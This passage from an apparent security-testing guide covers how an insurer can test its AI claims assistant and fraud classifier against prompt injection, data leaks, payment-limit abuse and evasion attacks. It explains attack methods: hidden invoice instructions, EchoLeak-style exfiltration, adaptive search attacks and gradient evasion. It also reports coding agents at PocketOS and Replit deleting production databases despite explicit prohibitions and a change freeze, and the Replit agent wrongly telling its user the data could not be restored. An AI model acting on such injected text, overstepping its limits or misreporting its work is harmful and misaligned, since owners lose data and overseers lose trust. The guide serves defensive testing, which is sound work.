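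- **Command line.** Suppose the insurer's software converts invoices by passing a command to a shell, the program that executes typed commands, and uses a file name that the model suggested. A semicolon in the name can start a second command. The testers use a name whose second part would create an empty file, then look for that file.

Under the AICM's AIS-10 control, auditors look for measures against unsafe output, including injected commands and scripts. AIS-13 requires firms to run AI tools in isolated environments, which limits the damage if a hostile command runs.

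### Search results under different users' accounts

A retrieval system can give a customer someone else's documents even though the claims database would never have let that customer open them. This happens when the software copies files into its search index without copying the access rights. OWASP recommends testing the index directly, without the model:

1. Create two invented customers and give each a claim file that contains a unique phrase. Load the files through the normal route.
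2. Search for both phrases under each customer's account, and record every passage that comes back.
3. Compare those passages with what the claims database allows the same person to open. Repeat for a broker and a claims handler.
4. Delete one file and withdraw someone's access to another, then search again. The old passages should be gone from the index and from any cache, a store of earlier results that software keeps to save time.

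Under OWASP's procedure, a test fails if an unauthorised passage reaches the model, even if the model doesn't use it. Millstone and colleagues' results show that checking only the answers can miss such failures. The six prompt rules reduced the share of trials in which an answer contained an exact protected value from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1 per cent of trials, compared with 55.1 per cent without the rules.

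Testers should also check whether the number of results leaks hidden data. In one of the trials, an agent could not see an email field but could still filter on it. It tried one fragment of an address after another and reported how many records matched, which exposed part of the hidden content. At the insurer, a count of one for "claims by Mr Novak involving water damage" would reveal that he had made such a claim, even if no text came back.

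### Limits, ordering and duplicate actions

A well-formed tool call can still break a business rule. Testers need each rule in writing, including its numbers, before they can attack it.

Testers check a 500-euro limit by requesting payments of 499.99, 500 and 500.01 euros, then a negative amount and an amount in another currency. To check ordering, they request a payment before the fraud classifier has returned a score. The code should refuse, but programs sometimes treat a missing score as zero. To check for duplicate payments, they send the same request twice. They also cut the connection just after the bank has paid, so that the assistant receives no confirmation and tries again. In both cases, the customer should get the money only once. A common solution is to give each payment a unique number and have the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

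Suppose a fraudster's invoice causes the model to request two payments of 499 euros for the same claim, each with a different payment number. Both amounts are below 500, so a check that considers one call at a time approves both, and the insurer pays 998 euros. This system would meet the acceptance criterion "no test input leads to a payment above 500 euros". The code follows the rule as written, but the insurer presumably meant 500 euros per claim. *Agenra* (2026) notes of its own checking software that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

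Once the insurer rewrites the rule, the check needs a memory of earlier payments. *TraceGrant* (2026) does this by keeping a remaining budget across the steps of a task. The insurer's testers would then try several versions of the attack:

- Both payments go through the same conversation, one after the other. The code should reject the second.
- The customer logs out between the payments. The total should belong to the claim, so a new conversation must not reset it.
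- Both requests arrive at the same moment. If the code reads the total for each before recording either, both will pass. It has to reserve the money first.
- The bank's reply to the first payment never arrives. *Agenra* counts an approved attempt against the quota even when its outcome is unknown, which is the safer choice here, although it may delay an honest customer.

There is less evidence for cumulative limits than for checks on single calls. Millstone and colleagues mention that a checkpoint should handle them but left them out of their experiment. The insurer also has to decide which payments count toward the total, since a fraudster who can't get 998 euros from one claim may file two.

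### Agents that delegate, remember and act irreversibly

Permissions can grow when one agent passes part of a job to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. To test for this, the insurer would start a read-only task, forge the handover to the finance agent and confirm that the payment service refuses to pay. Testers should also list all agents' permissions side by side, because *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that permissions spread across several agents can combine. An agent that can change a customer's bank details and another that can pay claims could together send money to a thief, though neither could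 do so alone.

Shared credentials make such failures worse, as PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, found in April 2026. During a routine task, a coding agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, on a user's machine. According to PocketOS's founder, quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete live data. The agent used the token to delete the company's live production database. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A tester could have found the problem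 by trying every destructive operation on a disposable copy of the system, using every credential the agent could reach.

Memory that persists between sessions needs its own test. In one conversation, the tester gets the assistant to store a note that a supervisor has approved payments of up to 2,000 euros. The tester then starts a new conversation and sends a forged call for 900 euros, which the code should reject. *AIRGuard* (2026) states the principle: "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." Genuine permission should also expire. To test this, the tester can have a handler approve a payment, close the claim, and then send the payment request, which the code should reject.

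Irreversible actions deserve the most testing, and firms can often make them reversible. At Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, a deletion through the website took effect only after 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API was immediate. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the API. Testers should try each destructive action through every interface, because the safeguards may differ. The insurer cannot easily recall a bank transfer, so it relies on a handler's approval for larger payments. Each approval must cover one exact request. To test this, a tester would obtain approval for 700 euros to the customer's account, change the account number before the transfer, and check that the system requires a new approval.

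The insurer can find further test cases in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. It contains 191 testable requirements, with chapters on access control, model output, retrieval stores and agents.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr says that Lemkin's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters, and that the agent could reach live data during development because the development and production versions of the application shared a database.

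The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described how to undo database changes.

Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The agent also generated the explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results, which is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. None of these accounts involves an attacker, and the agent's permissions were enough for a mistake to cause the data loss.

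A tester would have caught the problem by forging a tool call. The tester would have put a marked table in the production database of a disposable application, then used the agent's development credential to send a delete command without involving the model. The command would have worked. A second call after declaring a freeze would have shown that the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model. Asking the agent to respect a freeze would have been a much weaker test, because SaaStr describes nine days of work before the deletion and the agent could easily have behaved well during a short trial.

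Within days, Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. Replit now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads production data through a read-only copy. Enforcing the rule no longer depends on the model following it, but the agent can still change the production database indirectly. When a user publishes an application, Replit applies structural changes from the development database, including the agent's, to the production one. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A tester should therefore delete a column in development, try to publish without approving the change, and check whether the column still exists in production.

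## Testing the language model for prompt injection

The payment check in the insurer's code limits what a hijacked language model can do, but within that limit the outcome still depends on the model. If a hidden sentence in an invoice causes the model to pay 480 euros for damage the policy excludes, the payment may still pass every check in the code. The insurer therefore also has to test how easily outsiders can take control of the model.

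### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, the text is inside something the system reads, such as an invoice, a web page or the result of a tool call.

Both work because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is only a learned tendency, and any part of the sequence can still influence the answer. Developers can't remove the invoice's influence, because the model needs the invoice to find the total. Honest documents also contain instructions, such as "Please transfer 320 euros within 14 days" on an invoice, which the model has to treat as information about the claim.

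### How injection differs from jailbreaking

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to get harmful content, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for example to steal files or send emails in the user's name.

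A customer who tries to get bomb-making advice from the claims assistant is attempting a jailbreak. A carpet shop that hides text in its invoices to redirect payouts to its own account is using indirect injection, and the customer who uploads the invoice is one of the victims. The categories overlap when a customer types a message designed to make the assistant pay an excluded claim. This is direct injection, but many people would call it a jailbreak because it also breaks the operator's rules. Testers can usually detect a jailbreak from the assistant's answer, but a successful injection may leave the answer looking normal and show only in a payment or an outgoing web request.

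### The test procedure, applied to an invoice

Suppose a policyholder's hall carpet has rotted from years of damp, which the policy excludes. He uploads a genuine invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant. To find out whether this would work, the insurer's testers can follow OWASP's procedure for prompt injection:

1. Collect known attacks from public repositories or a testing tool. The set should cover the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, posing as the operator, and encoding text so that filters miss it. The testers set aside attacks whose success the insurer would accept, such as getting the assistant to write a poem, but keep them in case the insurer changes its mind.
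2. Tailor the attacks to the system. A stock attack that asks for a password is useless against an assistant that has none. The testers aim for payment of an excluded claim, details of another customer's claim, or a false note that a handler has checked the file. A higher price is a poor target, since a fraudster could simply print one on the invoice.
3. Pair each attack with a detector. For payments, the detector reads the simulated bank's ledger. For leaks, it looks for a unique phrase from another customer's file, both in the answer and in outgoing web requests. OWASP prefers such downstream checks to scanning the model's text when an attack aims at an action. Its sample detector for a stolen phone number, any series of digits, would raise an alarm at almost every answer about a claim.
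4. Send the attack by the route that real data takes. The testers upload the invoice as a PDF through the website, so that it passes through the same text extraction and filters as a customer's. To test retrieval, they first confirm that a realistic search returns the planted passage, because otherwise a clean result may only mean that the model never received it. They also plant attacks in documents that rank low in the search results.
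5. Add variations, such as synonyms, different formatting and other encodings. These mainly test the filters. OWASP gives resistance to variations little weight for severe attacks, because free tools can generate them by the thousand.
6. Run every attack several times, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system.
7. Judge the severity of each success. The test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks. A rare success still counts if the harm would be great. An alarm can make a success tolerable if staff can respond in time, but a bank transfer leaves them little time.
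8. Repeat the test before each deployment and at regular intervals, with updated attacks and detectors.

Some harms, such as misleading advice about what a policy covers, have no simple detector, so a person or a second language model has to assess the assistant's answers. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool language models used as judges, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

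The insurer should also upload a few hundred genuine invoices and count how many the filter rejects, because a filter that blocks every document containing an instruction would stop all hidden attacks but also most honest claims.

### The deployed system and the bare model

OWASP advises testers to attack the whole system, including its filters, but attacking the model alone is also useful. For example, the insurer could run 40 prepared invoices through the website ten times each, then put the hidden text from those invoices directly into the model's input, with the standing instructions in place and simulated tools that accept every request.

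| Result | Deployed system | Bare model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 400 | 400 |
| Hidden text reaches the model | 80 | 400 |
| Model requests a wrongful payment | 6 | 34 |
| Code rejects the request | 4 | No check in place |
| Simulated bank pays | 2 | Not applicable |

In the deployed system, the PDF reader loses the hidden text in 100 of the 400 trials, and a filter stops it in another 220. Only two trials end in a payment. This result measures what a customer with these invoices could achieve today, but it doesn't identify which part of the system provides the protection.

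The model follows the injected instructions in 8.5 per cent of bare-model trials and in 7.5 per cent of the trials where the text reaches it in the deployed system. Most of the protection therefore comes from the PDF reader and the filter. The PDF reader's protection is accidental, and switching to a better reader could immediately remove it. However, testing only the bare model would not reveal the two payments that got past the insurer's code.

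Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a coding test in which 9.26 per cent of injection attempts succeeded against the system that users know as Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's products, a classifier that detects risky cybersecurity content can pass a request to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had handled 95 per cent of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The system figure is the right one for customers, because the fallback is part of the product they use. Engineers need the separate figures to see that the weakness comes from the routing rather than the new model.

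### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

A static attack set uses the same attacks against every defence, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Static tests are popular because they are cheap and repeatable, but they can make a weak defence appear strong.

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team's attacks work in a loop: generate candidates, score how close each comes to the goal, keep the best and use them to generate more. They used four kinds of attacker:

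- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text;
- reinforcement learning, which trains another language model to write attacks by rewarding successful ones;
- search, in which a language model repeatedly alters the most successful attacks;
- people, through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The success rate rose above 90 per cent for most defences. Spotlighting marks trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Separate detectors that flag suspicious text did little better.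 The search attack beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent.

Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could continue, which helps explain the numbers. Nothing in them was obviously malicious, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate documents. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a hidden passage that reads like the firm's own claims procedure.

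These rates are not estimates of what an ordinary criminal would achieve, because the researchers deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power, and the search attack on the detectors received their confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely see. On a selected subset of cases, the human participants together broke every one, compared with 69 per cent for the search attack, but no single participant could necessarily have done so. Even with those reservations, the experiment shows that a low score on a fixed set is very weak evidence that a defence works.

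Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a safety check in its coding agent, and the firm recorded no successful attacks in 72 scenarios run ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how the security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time on a small sample. He arranged a website so that the agent's own reasonable steps led it to run his file, without ever telling the model to do anything harmful.

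Adding more attacks to a fixed set may not help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many versions of the same attack. The insurer's 200 injection attempts could be five methods, each worded 40 ways. Its coverage matrix should give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of prompts.

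Anthropic accepts the criticism of static tests and cites Nasr and colleagues, but it describes its own tests with optimised attackers as deliberately permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the evaluation and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices.

This objection has some force for the insurer, because every upload belongs to a named policyholder and 200 strange invoices from one household would attract attention. But a fraudster can rent the same language model from the same provider, build a rough copy of the assistant, test his invoices on it, and upload only the best one to the insurer. He would still have to guess the insurer's instructions and filters. It is sensible to run the fixed set at every release, to catch old weaknesses that have returned,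 and to hire skilled people less often to try to break the current version. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling these testers how the defences work.

### Injection rates in late 2026

Published attack success rates vary widely with the attacker, the setting and the number of attempts. One of the broader comparisons comes from Gray Swan, a firm that runs public red-teaming competitions. It built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The version Anthropic reports has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked against several models.

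An attacker with one attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The chance rose to 0.7 per cent with ten attempts and 1.0 per cent with 15. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4, 3.6 and 4.8 per cent. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the others. These differences are large enough that a firm should consider them when choosing a model. However, the benchmark uses fixed attacks, so the scores do not measure how well any of the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

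Anthropic's other tests of Fable 5.1 are harder. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to improve its attacks. The browser test uses attacks first developed against an older Claude model. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a check on the model's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with extra safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with |
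|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but they prevented the attacker from ever succeeding in only two more of the 38 scenarios. They therefore make a single attempt much less likely to succeed but barely hinder an attacker who can make 200. The coding results also depend heavily on the fallback to Opus 4.8, because all the successful attacks in the stronger test without probes went through it. Even this attacker was not fully adaptive, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran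 it unchanged.

According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent for robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. That is about 1 failure in 10,000 direct attacks and 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. The indirect figure is more relevant to an assistant that reads strangers' invoices. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the models. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark, models perform long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, but it sells security products and so has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

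Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Fable 5.1 is weaker in coding than in a graphical interface, though the coding attacker has since become stronger.

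Newer models are not always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. Fable 5.1 improved on its predecessor, but only ten weeks later Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version.

The insurer can use such figures to choose a model, but it still needs to run its own test. The closest published result is probably the tool-use part of Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0 per cent at 15 attempts. None of those attacks involved the insurer's instructions, its PDF reader or its policyholders' claims.

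### EchoLeak

In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could steal data from companies that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a firm's emails, chats and documents, by sending a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it as a zero-click attack, meaning the victim does not have to do anything.

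In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. Once the model reads the email, the instructions cause it to collect private information and put it in a web address on the attacker's server, and a request to that address delivers the information. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that about a dozen products had already suffered similar attacks, though EchoLeak did not need anyone to click the link. The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, and the attack then bypassed other safeguards.

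Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals used it.

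The attack depended on a chain of failures, so separate tests of the classifier, the model and the handling of links could all have produced reassuring results. To test the whole system, testers would plant a unique phrase in a confidential document, send the hostile email from outside, and monitor a server they control. If the phrase arrives there, the system fails the test, regardless of which safeguard failed.

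Willison attributes such thefts to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The insurer's assistant has all three if a claims handler uses it to summarise a file. It can search other customers' claims, it reads invoices from strangers, and the handler's screen might load an image from an outside address. The insurer needs the first two, but it can do without outside images. Blocking them in the display code stops data from leaving that way even when the injection succeeds, though the testers should look for other ways out, such as a tool that sends email.

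### What testing can and cannot establish

Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can only try hard to break it and fail. An attacker may write any text, and a test covers a tiny part of the possible texts. Running more tests helps less than it might seem to, because attackers do not choose their texts at random. If 10,000 attempts fail and one unusual wording works every time, the attacker will use that wording.

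Testing cannot prove that a language model is secure, but the same is true of ordinary software, and companies still rely on testing it. However, the standard fix for SQL injection prevents all attacks of that kind in the part of the program where it is applied, while training a model to resist one hidden instruction does not guarantee that it will resist the next.

The acceptable rate of successful injections depends on how much harm one can do. If the worst outcome is one wrongful payment of 500 euros, the insurer may reasonably accept a low rate, since it already loses money to forged invoices that involve no AI. If one successful injection could expose thousands of claim files, even a rate of 0.1 per cent is hard to accept when anyone can buy a policy and upload documents.

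The design should therefore assume that some injections will work. According to Penligent, a security vendor, guidance that OpenAI published in March 2026 similarly aims to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds, without relying on the system to recognise every malicious input. For the insurer, that means permission checks in code, a cap on payments and no route for data to leave through the handler's screen. Tests of these limits are also more conclusive than tests of the model, because they do not depend on the model's behaviour.

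Injection tests are still worth running. One successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, and repeating the same set of attacks can show that a new model version or a changed instruction has made the system more vulnerable. The tests also show how much protection each filter adds and how many honest customers it turns away. If no attack succeeds, the report needs to describe what was tested, because no test can support the claim that a system is "resistant to prompt injection". For example, "Two testers who knew how the filters worked spent three days on version 4.2 and obtained no wrongful payment" helps the person who approves the release decide whether three days was enough.

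## Testing predictive models for evasion

The insurer's fraud classifier takes figures as input, not text, so a hidden instruction in an invoice has no effect on it. But a fraudster chooses some of those figures, and evasion means changing them until the classifier gets the claim wrong. The man who split his false bicycle claim in two didn't need to know any machine learning.

### How evasion differs from other failures

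A classifier can miss a false claim for several reasons:

- **Ordinary error.** The claim happens to resemble honest ones, although nobody shaped it to.
- **Drift.** The world has changed since training. Carpet prices have risen, for example, or a new kind of fraud has appeared.
- **Poisoning.** An attacker has altered the examples from which the classifier learns.
- **Evasion.** The classifier and its training data are sound, but somebody built this claim to score low.

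Comparing the model's scores with investigators' findings on recent claims can reveal ordinary error, drift and some poisoning. It measures evasion poorly, because a successful evader's claim looks honest and investigators rarely review it, so testers have to create such claims themselves.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the figures in a claim, s(x) for its fraud score and δ for the changes the fraudster makes. He wants to solve this problem:

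minimise cost(δ), subject to s(x + δ) ≤ 0.7 and x + δ being a claim he could really file

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a close variant in which the attacker accepts any change within a fixed budget. Accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right after such a search. The search may miss a change that works, so the measured accuracy can be too high. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that this measure is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

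How the attacker searches depends on what he knows. With full knowledge, he has the model's parameters and can calculate how the model's error responds to each input figure. This set of slopes is the gradient. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

x_next = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

L is the model's error on the claim, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction (up or down) for each figure, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the allowed limits.

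With no knowledge of the model's workings, he can only submit inputs and watch the answers. A simple query-based attack makes a random change d and keeps it if the score falls:

x_next = x + d if s(x + d) < s(x); otherwise x_next = x

This version needs the score, which the insurer does not disclose. Other methods need only the decision, which a claimant learns when the insurer pays at once or passes the claim to a handler. But trial and error is risky in fraud. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone attacking an image classifier can practise before the real attempt, whereas every trial by a card fraudster is itself a fraud that may get the card blocked.

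An attacker with partial knowledge may know what kind of model the insurer uses and have similar data. He can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge and submit the resulting inputs to the insurer's model. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests for it in card fraud by altering transactions to fool a logistic regression, a simple model, and then trying them on a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

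OWASP lets testers skip the full-knowledge attack when nobody could plausibly steal the model's parameters. However, the insurer's testers already have the parameters, so the attack is still worth running to learn how bad the worst case is.

### Realistic changes to a claim

Researchers developed most of these attacks on images, where they usually let each pixel change only slightly so that people won't notice. Lunghi and colleagues note that hiding the change from people matters little in fraud detection, because investigators see only the few transactions that the system flags.

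The same limit also permits impossible records. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, give the examples of a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and a loan whose instalments do not match its amount, interest rate and term. Ordinary software could reject either one before the model reads it. And a uniform limit ignores who controls each field and what a change costs. Suppose the insurer's classifier uses five fields:

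| Field | Can the claimant change it? | Cost to the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | A smaller payout |
| Type of item | Yes | A matching invoice |
| Days between damage and claim | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Age of the policy | Only by waiting | Months of premiums |
| Number of earlier claims | Not downwards | An accomplice with a clean record |

Zeng and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on how it handles these limits. They attacked a neural network trained on public loan records, allowing the same size of change in both tests. When the attack ignored the rules and the researchers discarded impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful records remained. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step and changed only the fields a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3. The first test alone would have made the model seem nearly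 immune.

On a dataset of online payments, requiring the attack to use valid categories raised the number of successes from 0 to 93.7, but restricting it to fields the attacker controlled cut that to 4.3. The model relied largely on information that a fraudster could not change. The experiment's limit on the size of a change is not expressed in money, so an insurer would need to set its own costs.

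### The insurer's test

The insurer's coverage matrix includes 300 altered claims at every retraining, which is enough to catch a sudden deterioration. A fuller test could go like this:

1. Take 1,000 claims that investigators confirmed as fraudulent and that the classifier never trained on. It scores 900 of them above 0.7, so it detects 90 per cent.
2. For each of the 900, search for changes to the amount, the item and the dates that bring the score down to 0.7 or below. Require the fraudster to keep at least half the money, since otherwise the fraud may not be worth committing.
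3. Turn a sample of the altered figures back into complete claims, with invoices, and submit them through a copy of the website. Some combinations of figures may be impossible to produce with real documents.
4. Count the claims that the classifier still catches. It catches 540, so detection under attack is 54 per cent.

The attack succeeded on 360 of the 900 fraudulent claims that the classifier would otherwise have caught, or 40 per cent. If every fraudster adapted in this way, the classifier would detect 54 per cent of fraud. If only a quarter did and the rest carried on as before, it would detect 81 per cent. A better search might find more ways to evade the classifier, so 54 per cent is not a guaranteed minimum.

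The insurer should conclude that the classifier works against careless fraud but cannot be the only safeguard on automatic payments. At up to 500 euros per claim, the 360 additional misses would cost at most 180,000 euros per 1,000 fraudulent claims, which the insurer can compare with the cost of a remedy. To find the cause, the testers can repeat the search with one field held fixed at a time. If most successful evasions depend on claiming lower amounts, a rule in ordinary code that adds up a household's recent claims may help more than a new model.

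Random audits would help too. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) recommend having people carefully check a random sample of a model's predictions to estimate how much evasion is happening. The insurer could also retrain the classifier on altered claims (adversarial training). In Zeng and colleagues' attack on the loan model, this raised a measure of how well the model picks out the relevant cases from 0.105 to 0.316, about what the undefended model scored without any attack. Clipping extreme values, a defence that takes fewer resources, made no difference. The insurer then has to run a new attack on the retrained model and check how many more honest claims go to a handler.

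### Recent tests in realistic settings

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence because it tests a deployed system, Gmail. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. The researchers attacked this routing step instead of the scanners. Most of them worked at Google, but any outsider could have had the same full knowledge of the model, because Google had published Magika's parameters and Gmail used the same ones.

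Researchers tested Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify file types, by changing only bytes that do not affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes fooled it 90 per cent of the time across seven common formats. The researchers then took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and removed its file extension, which would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner. With Gmail's permission, they emailed the file to their own account, and it arrived.

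Keeping the parameters secret would have helped only partly. When the researchers prepared attacks on one retrained copy of Magika and tried them on another, 35 per cent succeeded with ten changed bytes, and attacks prepared on several copies succeeded more often. Google has since deployed a stronger version, and a well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time against it.

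Lunghi and colleagues built a card fraud attacker that learns from whether each payment is accepted or blocked. They tested it on synthetic payments against a random forest and a neural network, which caught 82 and 81 per cent of ordinary fraud. The attacker controlled the details of each payment but did not know or control the figures derived from the customer's and the payment terminal's history. Of the first 300 attempts, 80 per cent got past the neural network and 24 per cent got past the random forest. Over 4,000 attempts, the shares were 97 and 28 per cent. This difference could not be predicted from the models' detection rates for ordinary fraud. A random forest tested on real but anonymised payments was less resistant. Between 64 and 91 per cent of 4,000 attempts got past it, depending on how many fields the attacker knew and controlled.

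Commercial antivirus products also vary in how well they resist evasion. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested altered malware against the engines available through VirusTotal, a scanning service. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, but some others fairly consistently missed many of the samples.

An attack that works on digital images can fail once they are printed and scanned. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models to recognise filled-in bubbles on ballot papers, then altered images of empty bubbles so that the models would count them as votes. At a strength the researchers considered invisible on paper, the attack fooled two of the models every time in digital form but never after printing and scanning. It fooled another model in both forms. The researchers chose the models themselves, and no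 voting-machine maker is known to use them. They calculated that a 10 per cent success rate could reverse a two-point margin if every ballot carried the attack and 12 per cent of voters left that race blank. Accuracy of 90 per cent under attack may therefore be too low for some uses.

### Weak attacks that make a model look strong

A model can score well under attack because the attack was poor. Mahmood and colleagues first used a standard gradient attack on a network called ResNet-20. The network was still 64 per cent accurate even with no limit on how much the attack could change the image. That result makes no sense, because an attacker who can change the whole image can turn an empty bubble into a filled one. The network's confidence was so high that the computer rounded it to exactly 100 per cent, which made the gradient zero and left the attack with no direction to follow. When the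 researchers calculated the error from the network's raw outputs instead, accuracy fell to zero at the smallest change they tried.

This problem is called gradient masking, and it has a long history. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. Several checks can expose it:

- **Remove the limit.** Accuracy should fall to about zero. If the insurer's testers let the attack change every field freely and detection stays near 90 per cent, their attack is broken.
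- **Raise the limit in steps.** A larger limit should never help the model. ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 17 to 65 per cent as the limit grew, which should have alerted the testers. *Keep It Real* (2025) reasons that a model's resistance to small changes is more likely to be genuine if larger ones reliably defeat it.
- **Try an attack without gradients.** According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), such attacks alone are often enough to break a defence. If random search beats the gradient attack, the gradients are misleading.
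- **Try harder.** *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few steps, a badly chosen step size and the lack of attacks tailored to the defence among the common mistakes.

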